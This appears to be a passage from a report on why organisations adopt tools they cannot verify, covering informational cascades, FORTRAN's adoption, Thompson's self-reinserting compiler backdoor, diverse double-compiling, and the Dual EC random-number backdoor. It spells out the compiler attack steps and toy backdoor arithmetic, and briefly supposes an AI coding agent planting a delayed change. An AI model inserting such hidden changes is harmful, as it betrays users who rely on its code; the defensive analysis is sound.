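In an informational cascade, firms follow earlier firms' decisions regardless of their own evidence. The term comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), whose basic model can be applied to firms that consider a new tool one after another. Suppose the tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer three times out of four. Each firm sees what earlier firms decided but not their trial results.

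The first firm follows its own trial. Suppose it adopts the tool. If the second firm's trial goes badly, the evidence is evenly balanced and the firm tosses a coin. Now suppose the second firm also adopts and the third firm's trial goes badly. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 0.656 if the tool is good (0.75 × 0.875) and 0.156 if it is bad (0.25 × 0.625). A bad trial has a probability of 0.25 if the tool is good and 0.75 if it is bad. Multiplying these gives 0.164 for a good tool and 0.117 for a bad one, so the tool is still 58 per cent likely to be good. The third firm should therefore adopt it despite its own bad trial, and every later firm should adopt it too, whatever its own trial shows.

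If the tool is bad, there is still about a 19 per cent chance that the whole industry will adopt it. A thousand firms that pooled their trial results would almost never make that mistake. But in a cascade, the thousandth adoption adds no evidence to the first two, so a firm that sees a thousand satisfied adopters may be relying on only two trials, or on one trial and a coin toss.

A wrong cascade is more likely when a tool is hard to verify. If each trial is barely more accurate than a coin toss, as a short trial may be when a fault takes years to show, the chance of a wrong cascade approaches one half. Cascades still form quickly in these conditions. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the chance that none has formed after ten decisions is less than 0.1 per cent.

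Every firm in this example behaves sensibly, and none loses anything because another firm adopted the tool. The damage occurs because a firm that follows the others doesn't reveal its own information. Banerjee showed that people might all agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices, so that later ones would have more independent decisions to learn from.

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) studied a broader kind of copying in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983. They asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, and distinguished three processes. Coercive pressure comes from governments or from organisations that a firm depends on, such as a customer that insists on a particular cloud platform. In the mimetic process, organisations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions,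 whose members train in similar ways and bring the same ideas to every employer.

A manager may also copy others for self-protection. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations can have good reason to imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarises the idea as "share the blame", meaning that a manager who decided as others did is judged more favourably for the same financial result. A head of IT whose widely used software fails can point to the other companies that bought it, an excuse that isn't available to one who chose an obscure alternative or delayed a popular tool for a year of tests.

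Scharfstein and Stein explained this by assuming that able managers tend to see the same evidence while poor ones see random noise, so agreeing with others is a sign of ability. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, showed that managers in the model would usually imitate each other even without this assumption.

### Telling imitation from competition

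Under all these explanations, organisations behave in much the same way from the outside, adopting one after another a tool that none of them has properly examined. The explanations differ in what would make the organisations stop.

Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that when people conform because it pays to do as others do, their conformity becomes more robust as more of them join. A cascade does not become more robust as it grows, because later adopters add no information. If a respected laboratory published a bad test result, firms in a cascade might quickly abandon the tool, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma would keep using it for as long as their rivals did. Their responses would distinguish the two situations only if leaving were easy, because firms that would have to rebuild all their systems might stay in either case.

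The paper's farming examples illustrate imitation and show how hard it is to prove. Iowa farmers interviewed about hybrid corn, which spread there between 1928 and 1941, had waited nine years on average between hearing of it and planting it. The reason they gave most often for adopting it was that their neighbours had. That suggests imitation rather than competition, since neighbouring farmers hardly take customers from each other. But the farmers could also see how well the corn grew next door, so they may have been learning from its results as well as copying their neighbours.

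In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, nobody planted a new hybrid seed in 1945, but 60 per cent did in 1947. It yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 only 3 per cent planted it, because the villagers had decided that the crop tasted worse. They had discovered this only when they ate it, after the harvest had shown the higher yield, but they could simply return to their old seed.

Organisations without competitors provide another test. If water companies that cannot lose customers adopt unchecked AI tools as fast as retailers do, competition is unlikely to be the main reason. Researchers could also compare markets where the leading firms are close together with those where one is far ahead. Competition should lead to fewer checks where the leading firms are close, while imitation gives no particular reason to expect a difference. Researchers could test whether managers are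 protecting themselves by comparing firms run by owners with those run by hired managers, since an owner bears the loss and gains little from sharing the blame.

Firms' attitudes to regulation can also help show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a cascade. In the original two-firm game, a rule that forced both firms to check would raise their earnings from 3 to 4.5, so both should welcome it. A firm in a cascade would see the rule as a waste of money because it believes the tool is probably sound. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. This fits a prisoner's dilemma, but a large company may also support rules because its smaller rivals would find them harder to afford.

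More than one explanation can apply to the same tool. A cascade may decide which tool an industry adopts, and competition may then keep firms using it after they begin to doubt it. The remedies differ, though, because information can change a cascade. In a simulation by Bikhchandani and colleagues with private trials that were right three times out of four, the chance of a correct cascade was 81 per cent. It rose to 98 per cent with an average of ten public test results per thousand adopters, even though each result was no more reliable than a private trial. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same results would change nothing unless they persuaded customers to leave.

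### When waiting pays

The third premise is that the first firm to move gains a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this may be wrong, and cited work arguing that the advantages of coming later often outweigh those of going first. A later firm can learn from the leader's research, knows more about the market and the regulations, and may have more flexible equipment. In the two-firm game, with an expected loss of 2 and a check that costs 0.5, the dilemma disappears if skipping the check wins less than 1.5 of the rival's market. For example, if the faster firm takes 6 and the slower one 4, both do better to check.

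However, if every firm hopes to learn from the first adopter, none wants to be first. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that the best-informed firm will tend to decide first, because it gains least from waiting. Others then follow it without question, so the whole industry may depend on one firm's judgement.

Customers can also reduce the advantage of skipping the check by preferring suppliers that have done it. In theory, if customers treat silence as a bad sign, firms with good products will prove their quality, and those with slightly worse products will follow until only the worst stay silent. This works only if customers can tell proof from a confident manner. Hila argues that AI companies may gain more by making their systems seem trustworthy than by making their outputs easy to check.

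Proof also has to address what the customer doubts. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale in which a seller's AI agent sets the price and a buyer's AI agent decides whether to accept it. Suppose both agents must leave the buyer 20 per cent of what the product is worth to the buyer, but each relies on its own estimate of that worth. If the seller's agent estimates 100 and the buyer's agent estimates 90, the seller's agent asks for 80, the buyer's agent will pay at most 72, and there is no sale.

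The seller could prove that its agent followed the 20 per cent rule, but that would not help, because the two sides disagree about the product's value. The sale would go ahead if evidence raised the buyer's estimate to 100. Similarly, proof that a supplier followed its own security procedures will not reassure a customer who doubts that those procedures make its software secure.

Sellers may not offer the right amount of proof. In Xie's model, they offer too little when much of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer need to inspect for themselves. They can also offer too much when the proof mainly helps them charge more.

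In some fields, organisations adopt too little. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) considers AI scribes, which transcribe a doctor's consultations and write up the notes. England's NHS plans to introduce them nationally and hopes for large gains in productivity. Doctors readily use them to save time on paperwork, but the larger gains require clinics to reorganise their appointments around the time saved. A doctor who changes their appointments alone has to work with a booking system, administrative staff and colleagues that still follow the old timetable.

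In Ercole's model, each doctor can reject the tool, use it only for paperwork, or reorganise their work around it. Suppose using it for paperwork brings a doctor a net gain of 2 whatever colleagues do, while reorganising brings a gain of 4 if enough colleagues do the same and a loss of 2 if too few do. It is then stable for all the doctors to use the tool only for paperwork, and also for all of them to reorganise. The stag hunt between two firms likewise has two stable patterns, but here each doctor holds back because the others have not adopted the tool fully. Doctors also copy their colleagues and may doubt that the hospital will share the gains with them, which makes the change even harder.

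Ercole expects the trap to be worst for the technologies that could most benefit the health system as a whole. The model has not been fitted to data from real clinics, but it gives a reason why the same hospital might adopt a convenient tool quickly and a more valuable change slowly. Paying individual doctors to adopt the scribe, a common kind of policy, would mostly increase the number who use it for paperwork.

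## Compilers: decades of trust before a way to check

The history of compilers can be used to test these explanations. Almost every organisation that uses computers depends on compilers, but very few have examined one. There are good records of how programmers came to rely on them from the 1950s onwards.

A computer's processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory or adding two numbers. A programmer would rather write *total = price + tax*, which a compiler translates into instructions that fetch the price, add the tax and store the result. The programmer's text is called the source code, and the file of instructions the machine runs is called the executable. People who review a program usually read its source code, so they rely on the compiler to produce an executable that does the same thing.

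### How sceptics took up FORTRAN

In 1954 most programmers wrote machine instructions, or something close to them, by hand. John Backus led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalled that programmers were convinced no machine could write efficient programs, partly because earlier systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Most customers who heard the team's plans didn't believe its claims. Backus feared that customers would reject the compiler if the programs it produced ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

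But writing programs by hand was expensive. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer.

IBM released FORTRAN for its 704 computer in April 1957. In *Present Status of FORTRAN*, Backus (1957) reported on 35 sites that summer, 23 of which had the right equipment and suitable work. He gave later figures in *Automatic Programming* (1958). George Ryckman of General Motors, an early customer, described his laboratory's experience in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*.

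| Date | Users | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | 23 sites able to use FORTRAN | 35 per cent used it for at least half their programs |
| End of 1957 | General Motors' research laboratories | 40 per cent of the computer's workload |
| April 1958 | 26 sites | Over half used it for more than half their problems |
| Autumn 1958 | About 60 sites | An estimated half or more of all new machine instructions |

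Most of these figures come from IBM, which was selling the computers, but the customer's account is consistent with them. Ryckman reported that the total cost of a typical programming job, including computer time, fell by a factor of two and a half. Backus cited a contract programming firm whose cost per working instruction fell to about a quarter of what it had been. He also cited users who found that the compiled programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones.

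At a 1978 conference, a former sceptic asked Backus why people had accepted FORTRAN so quickly, and whether it was "simply the thing to do". According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Backus thought there were many reasons, "but mainly it was economics". If he was right, a laboratory with no competitors would have had the same reason to adopt it. FORTRAN is therefore better evidence for the first premise, that benefits show early, than for the third, that organisations that wait lose ground to rivals.

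Some programmers did read what the compiler produced. Ryckman recalled that it was "great sport" to scan the output and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. In *Questions and Discussion* (1960), a speaker named Mersel told of programmers who looked at some FORTRAN output and joked that if it was 90 per cent as good as the average programmer's work, the average programmer should be fired. Even the people who wrote the compiler found its output hard to judge. In *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus said they often thought the compiler had made a mistake, studied the program carefully and finally realised it was correct.

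None of these people describes routinely checking the output. Each line of FORTRAN produced about seven machine instructions on average, so reading them all would have taken up much of the time the compiler saved. Adopters doubted its speed most, and they could test that with a clock. They discovered wrong translations when a program failed, and IBM's team spent the summer of 1957 correcting the errors customers reported.

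Some faults were much harder to trace. John Van Gardner, an engineer who looked after an IBM computer at Lockheed, described one in *Fortran And The Genesis Of Project Intercept*. Programs sometimes gave wrong results although programmers could find no error in the source code, and recompiling the same code fixed them. Van Gardner compared the punched cards from the two compilations and found that they differed. The compiler was sound, but the computer's magnetic drum had occasionally supplied zeros instead of data. He could discover this only because a compiler should produce the same output from the same input every time.

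Accounts differ on whether customers could have examined the compiler itself. Backus wrote that IBM sent each site a complete listing, a volume four or five inches thick. Van Gardner remembered that customers could not get listings, and that his branch manager eventually obtained one on microfilm, which had to stay under IBM's control. Both men were writing from memory and may have had different years in mind.

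Customers who adopted FORTRAN kept using it. At General Motors' laboratories, it grew to account for almost all computing, and in 1978 it still made up half of the work on three much newer machines.

### A tampered compiler that leaves no trace

The faults described so far were accidental, but in the early 1970s two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, considered what an attacker could do. They were examining Multics, a Honeywell operating system that let many people share one computer. As they recounted in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), the Air Force had proposed a project to improve Multics's security, and Honeywell had at first declined because it considered the system secure enough. The officers' job was to find evidence that it needed improvement.

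In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974) looked for ways to install a trap door, a hidden way into the Multics system. If an attacker alters only the executable, reading the source code won't reveal the change, but recompiling the source code produces a clean copy. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code for this purpose. Karger and Schell described a way round this defence. An attacker could tamper with the compiler so that it reinserted the trap door whenever anyone recompiled the system. Because the Multics compiler was written in the language it translated, it could also reinsert the tampering into new copies of itself.

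The officers did not build this, but they planted a simpler, harmless trap door in the copy of Multics that its developers used. Changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell unknowingly delivered the trap door to the Pentagon. The officers' report hinted that it existed, yet nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at a General Motors site noticed an odd error message.

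Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, did build a self-restoring version, and explained it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with an innocent example of how a compiler can contain information that its source code doesn't. Programmers write \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first time, someone must put 11 in the compiler's source code. Once that version has been compiled, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the existing compiler will supply the number. Every later version inherits the number, although the source code no longer mentions it.

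Thompson's attack used the same effect:

1. He altered the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
2. He added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it would insert both alterations into the result.
3. He compiled this altered source code once, with the normal compiler, and installed the resulting executable as the official compiler.
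4. He removed both alterations from the source code.

From then on, anyone who read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. If they recompiled the login program, the tampered compiler would add the secret password. If they recompiled the compiler first, they would get another tampered compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could equally have tampered with any other program that handles programs, or with the processor's built-in code.

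Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, wrote that Thompson used it on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. According to thaliaarchi, in *Trusting Trust*, a member of another department saw that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The department rebuilt it from a lower-level version, which accidentally removed the tampering. If this account is right, a small programming mistake by Thompson exposed the attack, and reading the source code played no part.

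### Real attacks on build tools

Attackers have since tampered with programming tools, including the Delphi compiler in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015 (wiert.me, *Ken Thompson*, 2016). The Delphi virus altered one of the compiler's library files, so every program compiled with it carried the virus and could infect another programmer's copy of the compiler.

In the XcodeGhost attack, someone posted altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Many programmers in China used these copies because downloading the real tools from Apple was slow, and unknowingly put malicious code into their apps, including a version of the messaging service WeChat. About 128 million people downloaded an infected app. The programmers could have used Apple's own software to find out within minutes that the copies were not genuine.

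The attack on SolarWinds, an American company that makes software for managing networks, came closer to Thompson's. In 2020, intruders on the company's build computer waited until it began to compile the product, swapped one source file for their own version, and put the original back afterwards. The stored source code therefore stayed clean. SolarWinds digitally signed the result, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. In December, about nine months after the first tampered update went out, the security company FireEye discovered the attack while investigating a breach of its own systems.

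As far as is known, neither the XcodeGhost nor the SolarWinds attackers made a compiler copy their tampering into new versions of itself. They did not need to, because hardly anyone was comparing executables with source code.

### Checking one compiler with another

Several obvious defences against Thompson's attack fail. Wheeler pointed out that comparing a modern compiler's executable with its source code by hand would take far too much work, and that recompiling everything with a tampered compiler is useless. Compiler makers often have a compiler compile itself twice and check that the results match, but a tampered compiler can pass this test by inserting the same tampering each time.

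David A. Wheeler published a better test, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose an adopter has the executable of a compiler, A, the source code that supposedly produced it, and an unrelated compiler, T, for the same language.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result X.
2. Use X to compile A's source code. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

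X and A will contain different instructions because T and A translate differently. But if T translated correctly, X does what A's source code specifies, so it should turn any program into exactly the same executable as an untampered A would. An untampered A that compiles its own source code produces another copy of A, so Y should be identical to A. If A contains something that isn't in its source code, Y will lack it and the two files will differ.

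This version works for a compiler that was used to compile itself. Often an earlier compiler produced A, so the adopter compiles that earlier compiler's source code in the first step. The 2005 paper covered only the first case. The dissertation covered both and gave a formal proof, with the help of a theorem-proving program.

The proof requires that the adopter has the source code, that T can compile it, and that the compiler that produced A gives the same output each time. This last condition may mean removing the date and time that some compilers put in their files. T can be slow, produce slow programs or be intended for another type of computer.

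Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: a small one for the language C, two small ones for Lisp (one deliberately corrupted), and GCC, a large C compiler widely used in industry. The corrupted compiler failed the test, as it should. GCC eventually passed, but only after a colleague helped Wheeler work out why several attempts had failed when they should have succeeded. A mismatch can therefore have an innocent cause, which takes someone time to find.

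*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* argues that the test does more than move the adopter's trust from A to T, which might contain the same tampering. The adopter is using T to check A, so an attacker would have to subvert both. T could be malicious and the test would still work, as long as T's tampering did not affect this compilation. The adopter can also choose T after the attack has taken place, use several compilers in turn, or write a simple one for the purpose.

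If attackers had altered one compiler in a hundred, each independently, the chance that they had altered both of two given compilers would be one in 10,000. For the attack to go unnoticed, the second compiler would also have to recognise the first one's source code and insert exactly matching changes. The weak point is the assumption that the alterations are independent, since compilers can share code, authors or a download site.

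Passing the test shows only that the source code matches the executable. Someone still has to read the source code, which may contain mistakes or unwelcome features. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 Microsoft compiler that quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, which his method would not normally detect.

### Repeatable builds and a tiny seed

Wheeler's comparison works because the same source code always produces the same file, and programmers have extended this property from compilers to other software. In a reproducible build, anyone who repeats the compilation gets an identical file, so independent volunteers can compile a program and compare their copies with the one users download. If an attacker has altered a supplier's build computer, as happened at SolarWinds, the copies will differ. Only one honest volunteer needs to notice, which partly avoids the problem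 in the game between users and developers, where each user would rather leave the checking to others.

Small differences, such as the time of compilation, the name of a folder or the order in which a computer lists its files, often prevent two builds of the same source code from matching. Debian, a large volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system, began systematically removing these differences in 2013. More than nine in ten of its packages are now reproducible in its tests. However, many of these tests compile a package twice and compare the results, which does not prove that either matches the file users receive. Outsiders also cannot repeat the build of commercial software if its maker keeps the source code secret, as SolarWinds did.

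Reproducible builds alone do not defeat Thompson's attack, because volunteers who all use the same tampered compiler will all get the same tampered file. Another group of programmers has therefore tried to build everything from a starting program, or seed, small enough for a person to check. The seed builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, until the chain reaches a full compiler. In 2023 the developers of Guix, another free software distribution, announced a chain that begins with a 357-byte program, about the length of two or three sentences. They still needed a working Linux computer and an existing program to direct the process, and anyone who inspects the seed also has to trust the source code of every later step.

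### Honest mistakes in trusted compilers

A compiler's executable can match its source code and still translate programs wrongly. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah reported on Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. These programs avoided parts of the language that the C standard leaves undefined, so each had only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

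"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC had 79 of the bugs, and its developers considered 25 of those serious enough to hold up a new release. By then people had been using GCC for more than 20 years. That use had exposed the faults that ordinary programs trigger, but not those that appear only in unusual combinations of code, so many of the bugs had probably done little harm.

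The compiler CompCert did much better. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy in France, had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning, and a small trusted program had checked each step of the proof. Yang and colleagues found a few errors in early versions, all in parts the proof did not cover. Once these were fixed, the team found no wrong translations in six years of processor time. Such proofs take a lot of work, and CompCert produced somewhat slower programs than the best ordinary compilers. But as Wheeler noted, a proved compiler could still serve as the T in his test of a faster one.

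Honest mistakes and sabotage require different remedies. Wheeler judged random testing extremely unlikely to expose a maliciously altered compiler, because the tests would have to include the program that triggers the attack. A proof about CompCert's source code does not rule out tampering with the tools that turn that code into an executable.

### Why the check came so late

| Year | Event | Years after FORTRAN's release |
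|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Karger and Schell describe the compiler attack | 17 |
| 1984 | Thompson makes it widely known | 27 |
| 2005 | Wheeler publishes a practical test | 48 |
| 2011 | Yang and colleagues compare compilers on random programs | 54 |
| 2023 | Guix builds a compiler from a 357-byte seed | 66 |

Wheeler's test came 31 years after the first warning. It needed computers fast enough to compile a compiler several times, source code that outsiders could obtain, and at least two separate compilers for the same language. These conditions arose mostly for other reasons. Free compilers such as GCC spread because people wanted to use and modify them, and compiler makers already wanted repeatable output because it made their mistakes easier to find.

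Technical obstacles probably don't explain the whole delay. The test has three steps, and Wheeler credits an earlier programmer, Henry Spencer, with posting the basic idea in a few sentences. Most adopters had little reason to check their compilers. They knew of hardly any attacks, so they expected to lose little, and a firm that tested its compiler would have paid for the test itself while every other user shared the benefit.

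Most of the money for this work came from public bodies and volunteers. The US Air Force paid for Karger and Schell's research, but in 1976 it ordered an end to its computer security research, which Karger and Schell describe as successful and inexpensive. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that advises the US government, partly supported Wheeler's work. Large technology companies later contributed to reproducible builds through a fund at the Linux Foundation.

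Nobody has shown that compilers caused great damage during the long wait for a way to check them. An ordinary business was probably right to rely on a popular compiler without examining it, because the savings were large and most faults appeared quickly. The Pentagon had more to lose from a hidden trap door, but it had no reliable way to test for one either.

### Are AI coding tools the next compilers?

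A common argument for relying on AI coding tools is that people once distrusted compilers too. The two are similar in that programmers doubted the quality of both, many adopted them anyway because the savings were large, and reading all the output would have cancelled much of the gain. In 1958 Backus predicted that advances in mechanising thought would let people request programs "with increasing ease and brevity".

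However, a compiler's task has a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. FORTRAN's 1956 manual described the whole language in 51 pages. Yang and colleagues could compare compilers because each test program had one correct result. If someone asks two coding agents to "make the invoice page easier to use", they may produce very different pages that are both acceptable, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either has made a mistake. They may also produce similar pages that are both wrong. Mersel noticed the underlying difficulty in 1960, when he said that people who struggled to instruct a programmer had often not yet formulated their problem.

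Compilers also normally give the same output for the same input, while a coding agent may write a different program each time. A supplier could reduce this variation by keeping the model and its settings fixed and removing the random choices. That would help an outsider confirm which model had produced a piece of code. It would not show that the code was correct, because the agent could make the same mistake every time.

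Compilers and coding agents also differ in what programmers keep. With a compiler, they keep and review the source code and can regenerate the executable from it at any time. With a coding agent, they usually keep the code it wrote, but the request may be lost in an old chat. That code is then the only exact record of what the program does, so not reviewing it is more like never reading the source code than never reading the machine instructions.

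AI tools are in one respect easier to check than compilers, because they usually write code in languages that programmers can read, and compilers and automated tests catch some of the mistakes.

The comparison with compilers is strongest when the request comes with an exact specification. Suppose an agent translates an old payroll program into a newer language. The adopter can run both versions on ten years of records and compare every payslip, much as Yang and colleagues compared compilers. The old program's output defines the correct answer, even where it contains errors that the adopter wants to preserve. But this test covers only the cases in the records and would miss a deliberate change set to take effect on a future date.

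## Proprietary libraries: faults that the seller can hide

Wheeler's test for a tampered compiler works only if the adopter has the source code. Companies that sell software libraries often keep the source code secret. The seller can read it, test it in any way it likes and ask the people who wrote it, while the buyer can do little except use the library and see what happens.

### Why better products may not sell

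Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show what such a gap in knowledge can do to a market. The security engineer Ross Anderson gave a simple numerical version in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose owners have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the owners know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will pay at most $2,000. Nobody sells a good car for that, so only lemons come on to the market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

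If quality varies by degrees, trade can stop altogether. In a version of Akerlof's model, owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car should therefore change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At any lower price, the average car on offer is again worth only three-quarters of the price to buyers, so no sale takes place.

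Anderson argued that security products have the same problem. A company that spends an extra year removing weaknesses from its encryption library can't charge more for it if customers can't tell it from a rival's. It may also lose the market in the meantime, because many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, and lock-in then keeps customers from leaving. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for a supplier in such a market to decide that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

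Akerlof named several institutions that counteract the problem, among them guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name protects buyers because they can stop buying from a company that disappoints them. This works for hamburgers, but the secrecy of an encryption library is a credence quality, so customers may never learn that a spy is reading their messages and may see no reason to stop buying.

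One objection to Anderson comes from *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), which argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers, so the lemons model, which requires an informed seller, doesn't fit. The best-documented case of a suspect library suggests that both views can be right about different companies in the same supply chain.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

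Encryption software scrambles messages with a secret key, which is usually a very large random number. An eavesdropper who can predict the key can read the messages, however good the scrambling is. Computers can collect only a little true randomness from physical events, so they use a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into as many random-looking numbers as they need.

The generator keeps a secret number, its state. It calculates each output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Some outputs become public, for example when a browser and a secure website openly exchange random numbers before they agree on a key. Anyone who knows the state can calculate every later output, so a safe generator must make it impossible to work back from an output to the state.

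The generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) uses two published constants, *P* and *Q*. A toy version with small numbers shows how they can hide a back door. Every calculation in this version keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The designer chooses *Q* = 5 and a secret number, 3. Since 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, the designer publishes *P* = 10.
2. A user's generator has the state 7. Its output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and its next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14.
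3. The designer sees the output, 17, and raises it to the secret power. 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14, the user's new state.
4. The user's next output will be 5¹⁴, which leaves 13. The designer can calculate it before the user does.

The trick works because (5⁷)³ is the same as (5³)⁷, and 5³ is equivalent to *P*.

In the toy version, anyone could find the secret number by trying a few powers. The real generator replaces powers with the multiplication of points on an elliptic curve, and its numbers are 256 bits long. If a user's state is *s*, the output comes from the point *sQ* and the next state from *sP*. If *P* = *dQ*, multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, so someone who knows *d* can use the output to find the next state. No known method can recover *d* from *P* and *Q* in a practical time, but whoever chose the points could have chosen *d* first. The generator drops 16 bits of each output,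 so the holder of *d* has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They substituted their own constant, for which they knew the secret number, and found that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state in every experiment. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. Nobody had explained where *Q* came from, so they couldn't tell whether the designer knew the secret number.

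### How the generator became a standard

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, supplied the design. NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four recommended random number generators. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes two papers from that spring in which outsiders had already shown that the generator's output was measurably biased, a basic failing. The generator was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

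Insiders had also asked about the constants. In an October 2004 exchange reproduced by Bernstein and colleagues, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the drafting committee, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key corresponding to a random private key. He wrote that *Q* could have been generated by a more open procedure, but the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he hadn't understood why this was significant.

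The Canadian company Certicom had worked out the back door by January 2005 and applied for patents on ways to use it and to prevent it. One of the inventors said he had wanted the possibility to be publicly known, "at first quietly". The application, with a clear explanation of the attack, was on a public website from July 2006, but hardly anyone had a reason to look for it. According to Bernstein and colleagues, it went generally unnoticed until December 2013.

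In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified documents, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards, including this one. Nobody has published the secret number, so the evidence that the NSA holds it remains circumstantial, though strong. But Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow.

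### The default in BSAFE

RSA Security sold BSAFE, a closed library that other firms built into their products, and made Dual EC its default generator. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal with the NSA that set this default. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue the previous year. RSA replied that it never designed or enabled back doors in its products. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as a secure advance.

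If those employees were right, RSA knew little more about the flaw than its customers did, as we would expect from the objection to Anderson, and the party that did know was further up the supply chain. An outside party paid the seller to include a component of doubtful quality, whereas in the lemons model buyers refuse to pay for quality they can't see.

Bernstein and other researchers showed that the weakness could be exploited in practice. They put their own constants into several libraries and attacked the encrypted connections those libraries made. With 16 processors, they broke a connection from one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and a connection from another in about an hour.

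### Why government validation did not stop it

US federal agencies must buy encryption products that an accredited laboratory has validated. The laboratory checks that a product follows the standard, partly by comparing its outputs with published correct answers. A faithful copy of Dual EC passes that test because its back door is in the specification. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own constants, but an implementation of Dual EC could be validated only if it used the NSA's constants.

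The review of the standard should have caught the problem. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, acknowledged that people had identified the bias and the possible back door during drafting, but that the resulting changes did not fix them. NIST had relied on the NSA for the elliptic curve expertise it lacked, and the drafting committee had ignored or played down outside criticism. There was already a way to choose constants that would prove nobody knew a secret number, but apparently nobody had ever used it. Some of the work was also done in a banking standards committee whose documents were not public, which made it hard to get comments from academics, as Kelsey noted in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*.

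*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an official review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST hire more experts so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. As the fifth premise describes, adopters had left the checking to the laboratories, the laboratories had left it to NIST, and NIST had left it to the NSA, which had supplied the design.

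Laboratories also missed ordinary mistakes. A validated version of the free library OpenSSL had a bug that made its self-test fail every time someone selected Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues inferred that probably nobody had ever used that option.

### Why firms kept it after the warning

In November 2007 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the random number generator under any circumstances. Academic cryptographers considered it dead, but in 2013 dozens of commercial libraries still offered it, including one from Microsoft, whose researchers had exposed the problem.

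Competition is a poor explanation, because a firm racing its rivals would be unlikely to pick the slowest generator available. Lock-in doesn't fit well either. Schneier pointed out that swapping one generator for another is easy.

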